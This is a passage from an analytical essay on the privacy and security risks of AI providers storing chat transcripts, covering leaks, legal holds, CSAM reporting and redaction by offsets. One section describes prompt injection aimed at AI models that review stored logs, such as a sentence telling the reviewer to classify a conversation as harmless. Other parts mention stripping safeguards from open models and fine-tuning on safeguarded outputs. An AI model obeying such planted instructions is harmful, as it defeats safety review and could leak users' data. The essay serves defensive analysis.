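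Zaman and Garimella's own results only partly support the argument. For country and gender, the model typically settled on the right answer after reading the first 5% of a user's history, so the remaining 95% added little. For age, it typically needed 70%. Openly personal messages were spread almost evenly, with 52.2% in the first half of the average history. A provider that keeps histories twice as long should therefore expect to hold roughly twice as many disclosures.

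Companies face the same problem. An intruder could map a company's network from the server names its staff mention over a year, even though a single name is of little use. Mayoral-Vilches warns that a few model providers now hold such details for much of the world's security work, and concludes that only privately hosted models can keep them confidential. His employer, Alias Robotics, makes such models. It has also collected 18 terabytes of these logs, with collection on by default, and offers parts of the collection to partners and customers.

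Detecting misuse makes it harder to avoid aggregating a user's sessions. Comparing an account's sessions over several weeks requires a record that links them, and a thief or a curious employee needs the same record to build a profile of the user.

One reply is that the risk depends on who can access the text, not on what it contains. On this view, a much milder dataset that anyone can download can do more harm than sensitive text in an encrypted archive that a few reviewers can open under supervision. The interview experiments, for example, used published text. Zaman and Garimella themselves recommend controlled access and contracts that forbid re-identification, and do not ask researchers to stop sharing conversations.

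Suppose, to use invented figures, that the provider has a 1% chance each year of losing its entire archive of 30 million transcripts, for an average loss of 300,000 a year. If 1,000 customers each held 30,000 transcripts with the same 1% risk, there would be about ten small breaches a year, and the average loss would still be 300,000. Spreading the archive out lowers the average only if customers protect it better than the provider does, and many small organisations probably would not. The reply is therefore right about the average loss. But the worst case is far more serious with a central archive, because a single breach exposes every transcript and lets the thief link records across organisations.

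The content of an archive still matters, because expected harm depends on both what is stored and the chance of exposure. If the provider held half as much sensitive text behind the same controls, expected harm would fall by about half. Access controls also do not stop a reviewer who has permission to read the text, or a court order, and they cannot recover a copy that has already left the archive. The hospital could revoke its stolen key within minutes, but the thief could keep the patient's record and try again next year with a better model.

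## Dangerous model outputs in stored transcripts

The longest sensitive passage in the hospital transcript is a hazardous completion, which is a separate category from secrets and personal data. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes the idea behind the term. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. By this definition, a dangerous passage is a hazard even while it is unread in a company's storage, because somebody might take it.

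The definition covers only true information. A model can write instructions that look alarming but do not work, and a classifier that identifies the subject may not detect whether the content is correct. A store of flagged transcripts therefore probably contains both dangerous text and text that only sounds dangerous.

If the model had refused to write the passage, the transcript would still show what the user wanted, which could interest the police, but it would not give a thief any new ability. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors often flag both refused and fulfilled requests.

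A hazardous completion endangers third parties who may never have used the model and cannot ask the company to delete anything, whereas personal data puts the person it describes at risk, such as the hospital's patient. Removing the developer's name from the transcript would not make the passage less dangerous, nor would closing the developer's account if a copy survived elsewhere. Deletion cannot take the passage back from a user who has already read it, but the provider can control how many other people could read it.

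### The selection effect

Safety systems flag the most dangerous transcripts, and companies then keep those longest. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 transcripts the imaginary provider flags each day actually contain a hazardous completion, and that its classifier misses another 11 a day. Suppose also that it keeps flagged transcripts for two years, the maximum in Anthropic's policy, and deletes the rest after 30 days.

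| Store | Transcripts held | With a hazardous completion | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged, kept 30 days | 29.97 million | 330 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| Flagged, kept two years | 730,000 | 73,000 | 1 in 10 |

If the provider deleted everything after 30 days, it would hold about 3,330 hazardous completions. Keeping flagged text longer raises that number 22-fold. The flags also help a thief find the hazardous completions. Bostrom warned that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, and a thief could draw a similar inference from a severity score. A thief could also run a classifier over an unlabelled archive, so the labels only save time.

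Flagged text also spreads to other stores, such as review queues and the datasets engineers use to train better classifiers. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to use conversations flagged for review to train models for its Trust and Safety team. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a page on a site that tracks changes to such documents, quotes wording that lets Anthropic use flagged conversations to improve detection or advance safety research even if the user has opted out of training. Such uses are reasonable because a classifier trained without real attacks will probably miss them. But deleting the original transcript doesn't remove text that has already entered a training set.

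Companies may also choose which customers' transcripts to store. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity. The customers whose traffic worries OpenAI most would therefore lose ZDR. OpenAI must tell the customer in writing, and may then store whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it.

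### Red-team archives

AI companies also produce dangerous text on purpose, through red teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do. In a 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more capable models, Anthropic lists large-scale human red-teaming of its classifiers and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Every successful attack leaves a record of the answer and the prompt that produced it.

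Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards and the training to refuse harmful requests. Testers can see what a model could do if its protections failed, without having to trick it first. The resulting archive could be much smaller than that of flagged customer transcripts but far richer in working answers, especially if experts have marked which ones are correct. Customer retention terms do not limit how long a company keeps the results of its own tests.

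Companies have published more about whom they tell of such results than about how they store them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure for tests of biological risk. Some findings should go to the public, some only to trusted experts and some to nobody outside the company. The Forum generally recommends publishing high-level findings, but adds that one confirming a specific new biological threat may be too sensitive. If a one-sentence finding can be too dangerous to publish, the transcripts behind it presumably need at least as much protection. The guidelines don't settle how long a company should keep those transcripts or how many employees should be able to open them.

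### Whether the archive makes an attack easier

An archive of hazardous completions adds risk only if it gives a thief something that was not already available. Much of what models write about dangerous subjects comes from textbooks, papers and websites, and a passage that repeats a well-known page adds little risk. Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing.

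Nick Bostrom argued that even public information can be harmful. There are countless ways to do harm and most of them are poor, so an attacker faces what he called a vast search task. Text that draws attention to the few promising ones shortens the search, even if every fact in it is public. He called this an attention hazard. A transcript may also contain something no public page has, such as the answer to a follow-up question about why an attempt failed. We don't know how often stored transcripts contain such things, and counting flags would not tell us.

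The thief could also ask a model their own questions, rather than being limited to what other people asked in the stolen transcripts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes established techniques for removing such models' safeguards.

The risk from a stolen archive therefore depends on how much it adds to the thief's best alternative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmful project takes 100 hours using public sources, 60 hours with a freely available model, and 55 hours with that model and the archive together. The archive saves the thief 5 hours, not 45, because the free model already saves 40. The saving should also shrink as the archive ages, because open models improve and may soon match the answers a stronger model gave two years ago. This weakens the case for worrying about old customer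 transcripts. It is also a reason to delete them, because although a thief gains more from recent text, the provider usually has less need for old text.

The objection is much weaker for the newest red-team results. If an unreleased model without safeguards can do something that no public model can, its stored answers may be the only ones outsiders could get, because they cannot query the model themselves.

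A collection may also be more useful to a thief than its passages would be individually. If one attempt in 50 gets past a model's safeguards, 200 successful answers would take about 10,000 attempts to collect, any of which could lead the provider to ban the account. A thief who copies the answers skips those attempts and leaves no record of suspicious requests. But this helps only with answers the thief wants, and someone planning one kind of attack would have no use for most of a large, mixed archive.

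A thief could also train a model on stolen transcripts without reading them. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) showed that fine-tuning a weaker open model on outputs collected from a frontier model can make it more capable of harmful tasks. This supports the concern about large collections, but it does not show that anyone would need to steal one, because the researchers obtained their outputs by using the frontier model.

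The argument is therefore convincing for recent, successful and expert-checked outputs of models that outsiders cannot use freely, but weak for most flagged customer transcripts, which include refusals, false alarms and facts from public sources. A provider could guard its red-team archive more closely than its ordinary review queue for this reason.

### Child sexual abuse material

None of these comparisons helps with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Each new viewer of a real child's abuse wrongs that child again, even if the viewer could have found the image elsewhere. The law also restricts possession itself, so the provider cannot treat storage as a neutral precaution.

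Yet American law also requires providers to report it. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider must report apparent violations to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of them. NCMEC then passes the reports to the police. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current law, a completed report counts as a request to preserve the reported material for a year, and the provider must keep the files secure and limit who can open them. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended this period from 90 days and allowed providers to keep the material beyond a year to help prevent the exploitation of children. It also raised the maximum fine for failing to report to $1 million for providers with at least 100 million monthly users.

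This is why ZDR has an exception for such images. OpenAI's software scans images and files when a customer submits them. If a classifier detects potential CSAM, the company keeps the image for manual review, regardless of the customer's retention terms. OpenAI says it does this because of its legal duty to report. The classifier can only identify possible abuse, and it might wrongly flag a clinical photograph from a children's ward, so a person has to check the image before the company accuses anyone. If OpenAI deleted the image as soon as the model answered, its staff could not correct a mistake or supply evidence for a justified report.

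PolicyRisk notes that the law does not require providers to search for the material. The exception exists because OpenAI chooses to scan and must report what it finds. It is narrow, because OpenAI keeps only the suspicious image. A provider can evidently promise to store almost nothing and still keep a small, defined class of evidence.

OpenAI restricts access to that evidence too. It writes in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that only trained experts on the responsible teams can see information from its abuse reviews, and that people review content only after a classifier flags it. Limiting access also protects staff, since this work can cause lasting distress. In its *CSAM guidance*, OpenAI tells developers who build on its models to keep records of each incident they report, including data that could identify the offender, so a small software firm may also have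 to secure some of the same sensitive evidence.

The possession laws also limit safety testing, because companies cannot keep a red-team archive. OpenAI says that testing models with CSAM is illegal in the United States, even if the material is simulated. Companies can match uploads against hashes of known images, but they cannot freely test whether a model would produce new ones. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn writes that red teams work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limit. Arkansas has made an exception for testing, but the exception does not protect anyone from stricter federal law. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to protect good-faith prevention work.

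Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers. A memorandum submitted to the UK Parliament in November 2025 argues that developers who cannot test have no way to tell when their safeguards fail. It describes a power for ministers to create legal defences for approved testers. An earlier version of that power expressly covered storing information from the tests, so the government had apparently concluded that some controlled storage was worth the risk, even for this material.

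US law is more complicated for fully synthetic images. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* describes a federal case in which the court dismissed a charge of private possession but let charges of production and distribution proceed. The dismissal rested on a constitutional rule about private possession, so it probably gives little protection to a company that holds such images on its servers.

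Text may soon raise similar problems in Britain. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) extends the law on possessing written guidance about child abuse to guidance on creating abuse images, though these provisions were not in force when the Act became law. The Scottish version covers anything that records information, which would seem to include a transcript. It exempts a service provider that unknowingly stores such guidance from a user and removes it promptly on finding out. It is unclear whether that exemption covers guidance written by the provider's own model. A company that deliberately kept the text as evidence would probably have to rely on the separate defence of having a legitimate reason to possess it.

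### Text that misleads an AI reviewer

Stored transcripts can also do harm even if no one steals them. Companies increasingly use models to review transcripts, and a model may mistake text in a transcript for an instruction. A user who expects a review could add a sentence telling the reviewing model to classify the conversation as harmless. An agent might also copy such a sentence from a web page into its transcript without the user knowing.

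xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes tests of the same weakness in live use, in which malicious users and tools try to divert the model from its task and make it send an email or leak private data. The tests did not involve stored logs, but a model that reads logs takes in the same kinds of text. The possible damage depends on what the reviewer is able to do. If it can only return a category and a severity, the worst result is a wrong verdict. If it can open other customers' transcripts and send messages, a planted instruction could turn the safety system into a way of leaking the archive.

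Storing a transcript gives such an instruction more chances to work. A live monitor reads the text once, but a company may run each new reviewing model over its old transcripts, and an instruction that failed on one model might work on the next.

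## How stored transcripts get out

Outsiders have gained access to stored transcripts through open databases, suppliers, contractors and courts. News reports call many of these events leaks, a word that covers both exposures, where outsiders could have read the data, and thefts, where someone copied it without permission. If the hospital transcript sat in an open database for a month and nobody looked, the patient would have lost nothing, but the hospital might be unable to prove that nobody looked and would have to replace the cloud key anyway.

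### Databases left open

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had suddenly become popular. They started with about 30 web addresses, most of which led to harmless pages, then looked for open ports, the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections. Besides the two ports that websites normally use, they found two more, and both led to the database. It required no password, and its built-in web page let any visitor run commands. One table held over a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, with users' chats and secret keys in plain text.

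Wiz found the database within minutes, avoided intrusive queries and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed it. The chats were exposed, but Wiz did not show that anyone had stolen them. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users' chat histories*, reports that a cyberattack also forced the company to pause new sign-ups that same week.

Software can write many log entries for a single request, so a million entries probably represent fewer than a million conversations. The table looks more like an engineering log, which programmers use to trace faults, than a store for safety review, because each entry recorded which internal service had produced it. A company could strictly limit how long it keeps its official transcripts and still leak them this way if its fault-tracing system had made another copy.

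A password on DeepSeek's database would have kept the researchers out, but disk encryption would not have, because a database decrypts its contents for anyone whose commands it accepts. If DeepSeek had kept chat text and keys out of the engineering log, visitors would have found mostly timestamps and the names of internal services. Visitors also had full control of the database, so they could have changed or deleted entries. An intruder with the same control over an oversight log could erase the evidence of their own misuse.

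A larger exposure, involving the app Chat & Ask AI, became public in early 2026. The app is a "wrapper", meaning that it passes users' questions to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its developer, Codeway, stored the chats in Firebase, a Google service for storing app data. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a configuration error let anyone register as an "authenticated" user and read the app's storage. An independent researcher who goes by Harry counted 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The files contained complete chat histories with timestamps, including questions about suicide and about making methamphetamine.

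Those figures are the researcher's own. They average about 12 messages per user, so many of the histories must have been short, but even a short history can contain something sensitive, such as a question about suicide. Harry copied a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse it. This confirms that an outsider could take the data in bulk, but it isn't evidence that a criminal did.

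Codeway fixed the fault in all its apps within hours of hearing about it, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Harry reportedly found the same kind of fault in 103 of 200 iPhone apps. Rules that let each user read only their own records would have prevented the Codeway exposure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have done little about it, because even if they had deleted the chats within a day, Codeway would still have had its own copy.

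Deleting old histories would have left less to find, but deletion helps less against an intruder who keeps returning. Suppose the imaginary provider, which stores a million transcripts a day, leaves its database open for 60 days. An intruder who copies everything on the first day and then returns daily collects about 90 million transcripts if the provider keeps them for 30 days, and about 67 million if it keeps them for 7. The shorter window shrinks the archive by more than three-quarters but reduces the loss by only about a quarter. Quick detection would matter more here than shorter retention.

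### Suppliers and laptops

A supplier can leak only the data its customer sends it. A billing company may hold names and account details. A gateway, which passes an organisation's requests to several model providers, handles whole prompts and answers, and a monitoring supplier may too. A thief who stole a supplier's data would get the whole hospital transcript if the supplier had received the full text, but would learn little about it if the supplier had received only safety signals.

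An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 shows the value of keeping transcripts apart from other business data. According to eSecurity Planet, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it did not expose conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

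If Anthropic's account is right, an intruder can get far into an AI company without reaching its transcripts. But the agents may not have been targeting the transcript store, so the episode is weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attack. Internal messages can also expose transcripts, because staff who investigate misuse may paste passages into a chat with colleagues, and those copies have none of the main archive's protection.

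Any program that runs under a developer's account can normally read Claude Code's unencrypted transcripts, so a single malicious program may be enough to steal them from a laptop. Full-disk encryption protects the transcripts if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off, but it doesn't stop malware from reading them while the laptop is in use.

Such malware could often read the hospital's configuration file directly, so the copy of the cloud key in the transcript would add little risk. But the patient's identity number came from a test command, and the transcript may be the only place on the laptop where it remains. Transcripts can also preserve keys from files the developer has since deleted, or from other machines the agent logged in to. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the agent invented patient records and short-lived keys, and by deleting old sessions early.

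### Reviewers and contractors

Companies pay some people to read transcripts. In September 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) described contractors doing this work for OpenAI. That month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit in which a few people ask to represent many. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

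These are allegations, but the scale is plausible. If 300 contractors each read 100 conversations a day for 250 working days, they would read 7.5 million a year. OpenAI had already described its practice in milder terms in December 2025, when a representative said that users could opt out of having their chats train future models and that the company shared minimal data with outside service providers. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* reproduces the statement. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a few million conversations are a small share of the billions that OpenAI stores. But opting out of training would not resolve the complaint if contractors also read chats for other purposes, such as safety review.

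This may have been a failure of disclosure rather than security. A contractor who opens an assigned conversation has not broken in, and the access would look normal in a log. Constantin notes that, under a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects the data must tell users. Hiring another firm to read the text would not remove this duty.

A company can also limit what each reviewer sees. Someone checking the hazardous passage in the hospital transcript needs those 2,400 characters and some of the surrounding conversation, but not the patient's number, which appears more than 10,000 characters earlier. Computers that block copying would help, although they cannot stop a reviewer from photographing the screen or remembering a name.

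### What a legal hold does

A court can order a company to preserve transcripts, hand them to the other side in a lawsuit, or let the public read them. A legal hold, which is a duty to preserve records for a legal proceeding, overrides scheduled deletion. The copyright case against OpenAI is an example.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations and authors brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, all the output logs it would otherwise delete. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as the API. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and customers with zero data retention (ZDR),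 whose text OpenAI had never stored. Law360 (2025) reported that District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in force in June.

A user who deleted a chat during this period no longer saw it in their account, but OpenAI kept a copy. It stored the preserved text in a separate system with strict controls. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. Because of the hold, this system contained exactly the text that would otherwise have disappeared, including whatever users had chosen to delete.

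Suppose a court imposes a 120-day hold on the imaginary provider. Its archive grows from 30 million transcripts to 150 million. Once the hold stops covering new transcripts, the provider again keeps 30 million for ordinary use, but it may still have to keep the other 120 million for the case.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs agreed to end the company's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025, and the judge approved this in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 listed websites, most of them news sites, wherever the users were. In October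 2025, OpenAI said it was still storing limited data from April to September and had not given it to the Times or the court.

### Handing over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine older logs. OpenAI compresses conversations before moving them to long-term storage, and afterwards its staff can search them only by a few details, such as the date. OpenAI (2025) said in a December court filing that finding every chat that mentioned The New York Times would mean decompressing billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample, but disputed its size and then who could read it.

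| Date | Conversations | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 1.4 billion | The news publishers propose a sample of this size |
| Mid-2025 | 120 million | They ask the court to order a sample of this size |
| August 2025 | 20 million | They select the sample that both sides will use |
| November 2025 | 20 million | Judge Wang orders OpenAI to hand over the whole sample |
| January 2026 | 20 million | Judge Stein upholds the order |
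| March 2026 | 88 million more | Judge Wang orders OpenAI to hand these over too |

OpenAI proposed to search the sample for the publishers' names and for runs of words from their articles, and to hand over only the matches. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant in this way, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI suggested that both sides rely on classifier results, which would show how people used ChatGPT without revealing what they wrote.

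Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce everything, finding that even chats without news content bore on its defence. Her reasoning has some force. If a company argues that people mostly use its product for harmless purposes, its opponents have reason to check the ordinary conversations instead of trusting the company's classifier. But OpenAI complained that none of the orders mentioned its narrower proposal, and the publishers had not argued that the proposal was unworkable.

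The judges relied heavily on de-identification. OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers, so it should remove the hospital patient's number. It is not designed to remove private facts that do not identify anyone directly, such as a user's finances or immigration status, though these can sometimes reveal who the user is. OpenAI also pointed out that the same court had let the Times withhold its own staff's chat logs, while the people in the sample had no part in the case and no chance to object.

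Judge Stein nevertheless upheld the order. According to the National Law Review, he distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose calls the authorities had wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the argument about the narrower search.

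OpenAI complied, and says it provided the data under tight access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. Judge Wang had also ordered OpenAI to give the sample to the authors who were suing, so several groups of lawyers and experts could now read the conversations. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary and deleted chats, so it did not include the chats that OpenAI had to preserve after users deleted them.

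The 88 million further conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They were probably better evidence for the publishers, since the filter would have hidden much of what the publishers were looking for. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as anonymous and recently discovered. A company that is unsure what it has stored cannot reliably tell its users what a court might obtain.

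### Accusations of deleting evidence

OpenAI objected to how much it had to hand over, and the publishers accused it of failing to preserve enough. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports that, in an earlier request for sanctions, they said OpenAI had compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT logs on 24 occasions since the start of the lawsuit, making them unsearchable. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that, in a new motion on 9 July 2026, they accused the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them.

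The second accusation rests on testimony by Vincent Monaco, a witness for OpenAI whom the court had ordered back for further questioning. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes the publishers' account of what he admitted, but the admission itself is blacked out, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is. OpenAI's spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the Times was trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

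Compression does little for users' privacy because the company can still restore the text, as it did for the 20 million conversations. It mainly makes searches slow and expensive, which can also hamper the company's own investigators. Deletion does protect users, but a company that deletes relevant logs after a lawsuit has begun may have to persuade a judge that it was not destroying evidence.

### When a court publishes the text

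Conversations that a company hands over in a lawsuit usually stay with the lawyers and their experts. But on 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the publication of one person's conversations with ChatGPT. The user had killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. The company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and the attacker then opened another.

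OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the logs kept sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that they had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual right to see court records, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy. It also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing, and nobody there had claimed a privacy interest in over a month.

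OpenAI also argued that the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. The judge found that OpenAI had failed to show this. The ruling leaves open whether the Act can cover chatbots, and another company might argue the point better. But for now, AI companies cannot assume that the Act will keep their users' chats out of public court files.

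The judge set the release for 8 December but made an exception for conversations about weapons and explosives. The plaintiffs, not OpenAI, had asked for these narrower redactions, which cover "tactical advice and operational guidance". She gave both sides 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for filing that material under seal. Treating hazardous completions differently from the rest of the transcript seems sensible, because the public can learn that the model gave such advice without being able to follow it. However, the sealed text still exists, and the court will hold another copy.

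The plaintiffs had also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused because ChatGPT's responses to a user who had described herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case. A highly sensitive passage can also be the main evidence of what a company's model did wrong.

Part of the text was already public by then. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles about the conversations that autumn, one of which quoted several unnamed sources. For this reason, the judge considered a blanket seal particularly inappropriate. A leak can therefore weaken a company's later argument for secrecy, even if the company did not cause the leak.

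Regulators may also demand records. The Canadian Press reported in October 2026 that British Columbia's privacy commissioner had ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the attack, and that the company was contesting the order.

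## Offset-only logging and redaction

A company can limit what a thief, a reviewer or a court obtains by leaving the most sensitive passages out of its logs. One way is to note where each passage was and what type of text it contained, without copying it. Such an entry is an offset record. If a detector found the cloud key in the hospital transcript, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
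|---|---|
| Transcript | T-4821 |
| Start | 12,040 |
| End | 12,080 |
| Type | Cloud key |
| Detector version | 3.2 |
| Confidence | 0.98 |

The confidence is the detector's estimate of how likely its classification of the passage is to be correct. The version matters because a later one might classify the same passage differently.

"Offset-only logging" is a descriptive name for keeping such records, not a standard, but it has precedents. Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service, can search documents for personal data and return either the locations (ONLY_OFFSETS) or a redacted file (ONLY_REDACTION), according to AWS's *StartPiiEntitiesDetectionJob*. Google's equivalent service also returns locations without the matched text by default, because the text is "potentially sensitive", as Google Cloud's *Quote* explains. If a customer turns on the include_quote option, the service also returns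 the text and may copy it into a database.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download to find personal data and secrets, poses a similar problem. An example in de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) shows that the filter's detailed output includes the text of each passage it detects, along with the start and end positions. A company that saved this output unedited would store the text it meant to leave out.

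### Pointers and deleted originals

The usefulness of an offset record depends on what happens to the original. In a pointer design, the company keeps the original under stricter control, and authorised people can use the record to find the passage. If the company destroys the passage, as in a deleted-source design, the record proves only that a detector reported something at that position.

Amazon's log storage service, CloudWatch Logs, hides sensitive data from most readers but keeps the original, which users with the "logs:Unmask" permission can see, according to AWS's *Help protect sensitive log data with masking*. The service checks for sensitive data only as entries arrive. AWS's *PutDataProtectionPolicy* warns that entries stored before the customer turned masking on stay unmasked, so a company that had logged keys for a year would have to deal with the old entries separately.

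Microsoft keeps the audit log for Copilot, its office assistant, separate from the text of conversations. The log records each message's ID and whether Microsoft detected a jailbreak attempt in it. It deliberately omits the prompt and the answer, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) explains that the prompts are in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Investigators collect them with a separate legal search tool. The message IDs point to whole messages, so they are less precise than offsets.

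OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for monitoring data, recommends something similar for AI systems that handle sensitive data or produce a lot of data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets a default of recording no prompts or answers. The recommended alternative is to store them elsewhere, under separate access rules, and record a reference. However, the section on how to write the reference is still marked "TODO", so one supplier's references may not work in another's product.

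With a pointer, an investigator at the provider can request the 40 characters and check whether they are a real key or the detector was wrong. If the key is real, the investigator can ask the hospital to cancel it. But the text still exists, so a court can demand it, and a thief who takes both stores also gets an index to the secrets. Letting the customer hold the originals would separate the two stores further.

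After the original is deleted, the investigator can still count findings, notice a sudden rise in them after a software update and warn the hospital that a key was in the transcript. The surrounding text may show which configuration file the key came from. But the investigator cannot check whether the 40 characters were a real key or a sample value, or whether the same key appeared in another transcript.

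Deleting the cloud key does the least harm, because the hospital should replace it anyway and nobody will then need the old value. Deleting the patient's number is harder to justify, since the hospital might need it to work out whom to notify. The hazardous passage is the least suitable for deletion, because without its 2,400 characters nobody can judge whether it was dangerous, wrong or a false alarm. A company could reasonably delete keys at once but keep hazardous passages for a limited time, with only a pointer to them in the log.

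Atlassian, which makes the workplace products Jira and Confluence, combines the two designs. According to its *What happens when data is redacted or deleted?*, a passage redacted by an administrator can be restored for 30 days, after which the original cannot be recovered. Redacting a Confluence page changes only the current version. Earlier versions still contain the passage unless the administrator deletes them, and deleting them also removes the record of other edits made in those versions.

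Investigators can answer some questions without the redacted text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tests a method for working out which of several AI agents wrote each part of a conversation. Replacing names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders barely changed the method's accuracy in seven of nine set-ups and reduced it slightly in the other two. An investigator could therefore use a redacted transcript to help work out which agent misbehaved, but not whose data it took.

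### Offsets that point to the wrong place

An offset is only useful to someone who counts in the same unit as the detector. A thumbs-up emoji with a skin tone looks like one symbol but consists of two Unicode code points (the numbered units that make up text), and the common UTF-8 encoding stores it as eight bytes. Microsoft offers three ways of counting in its text-analysis service because programming languages count characters differently, and warns that the wrong choice can cut a symbol in half.

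Suppose the hospital transcript counts code points and contains one such emoji near the beginning and otherwise only plain English letters, digits and punctuation. The patient's number runs from 20,500 to 20,509 in code points but from 20,506 to 20,515 in bytes. A program that deletes bytes 20,500 to 20,509 would remove six harmless characters and the first three digits, leaving the last six digits in the log. To avoid such mistakes, Google's Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers, reports separate byte and character ranges for text, according to Google Cloud's *Class SdpFindingLocation (0.7.2)*.

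Tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, are a worse unit for long-term records. A token may be a whole word or a few characters, and different models divide the same text differently, so an offset in tokens can't be interpreted without the exact software that divided the text.

Redaction also moves the text after it. If an 8-character marker replaces the 40-character key, the later text shifts back by 32 characters, so the patient's number starts at 20,468 in the redacted copy instead of 20,500. A program that applied the old offsets to the new copy would delete harmless text and leave the whole number in place.

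Software can avoid this by replacing the last passage first, because changing a passage does not move the text before it. It must also record which version of the text the offsets refer to. Atlassian's *Redactions* describes an interface that accepts a version number along with the start and end positions. Atlassian's *Remediate data found by a content scan* says that bulk redaction will not work if someone deletes the sensitive text by hand after a scan. An employee who removes one key by hand could therefore prevent the software from removing others.

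### What a record gives away

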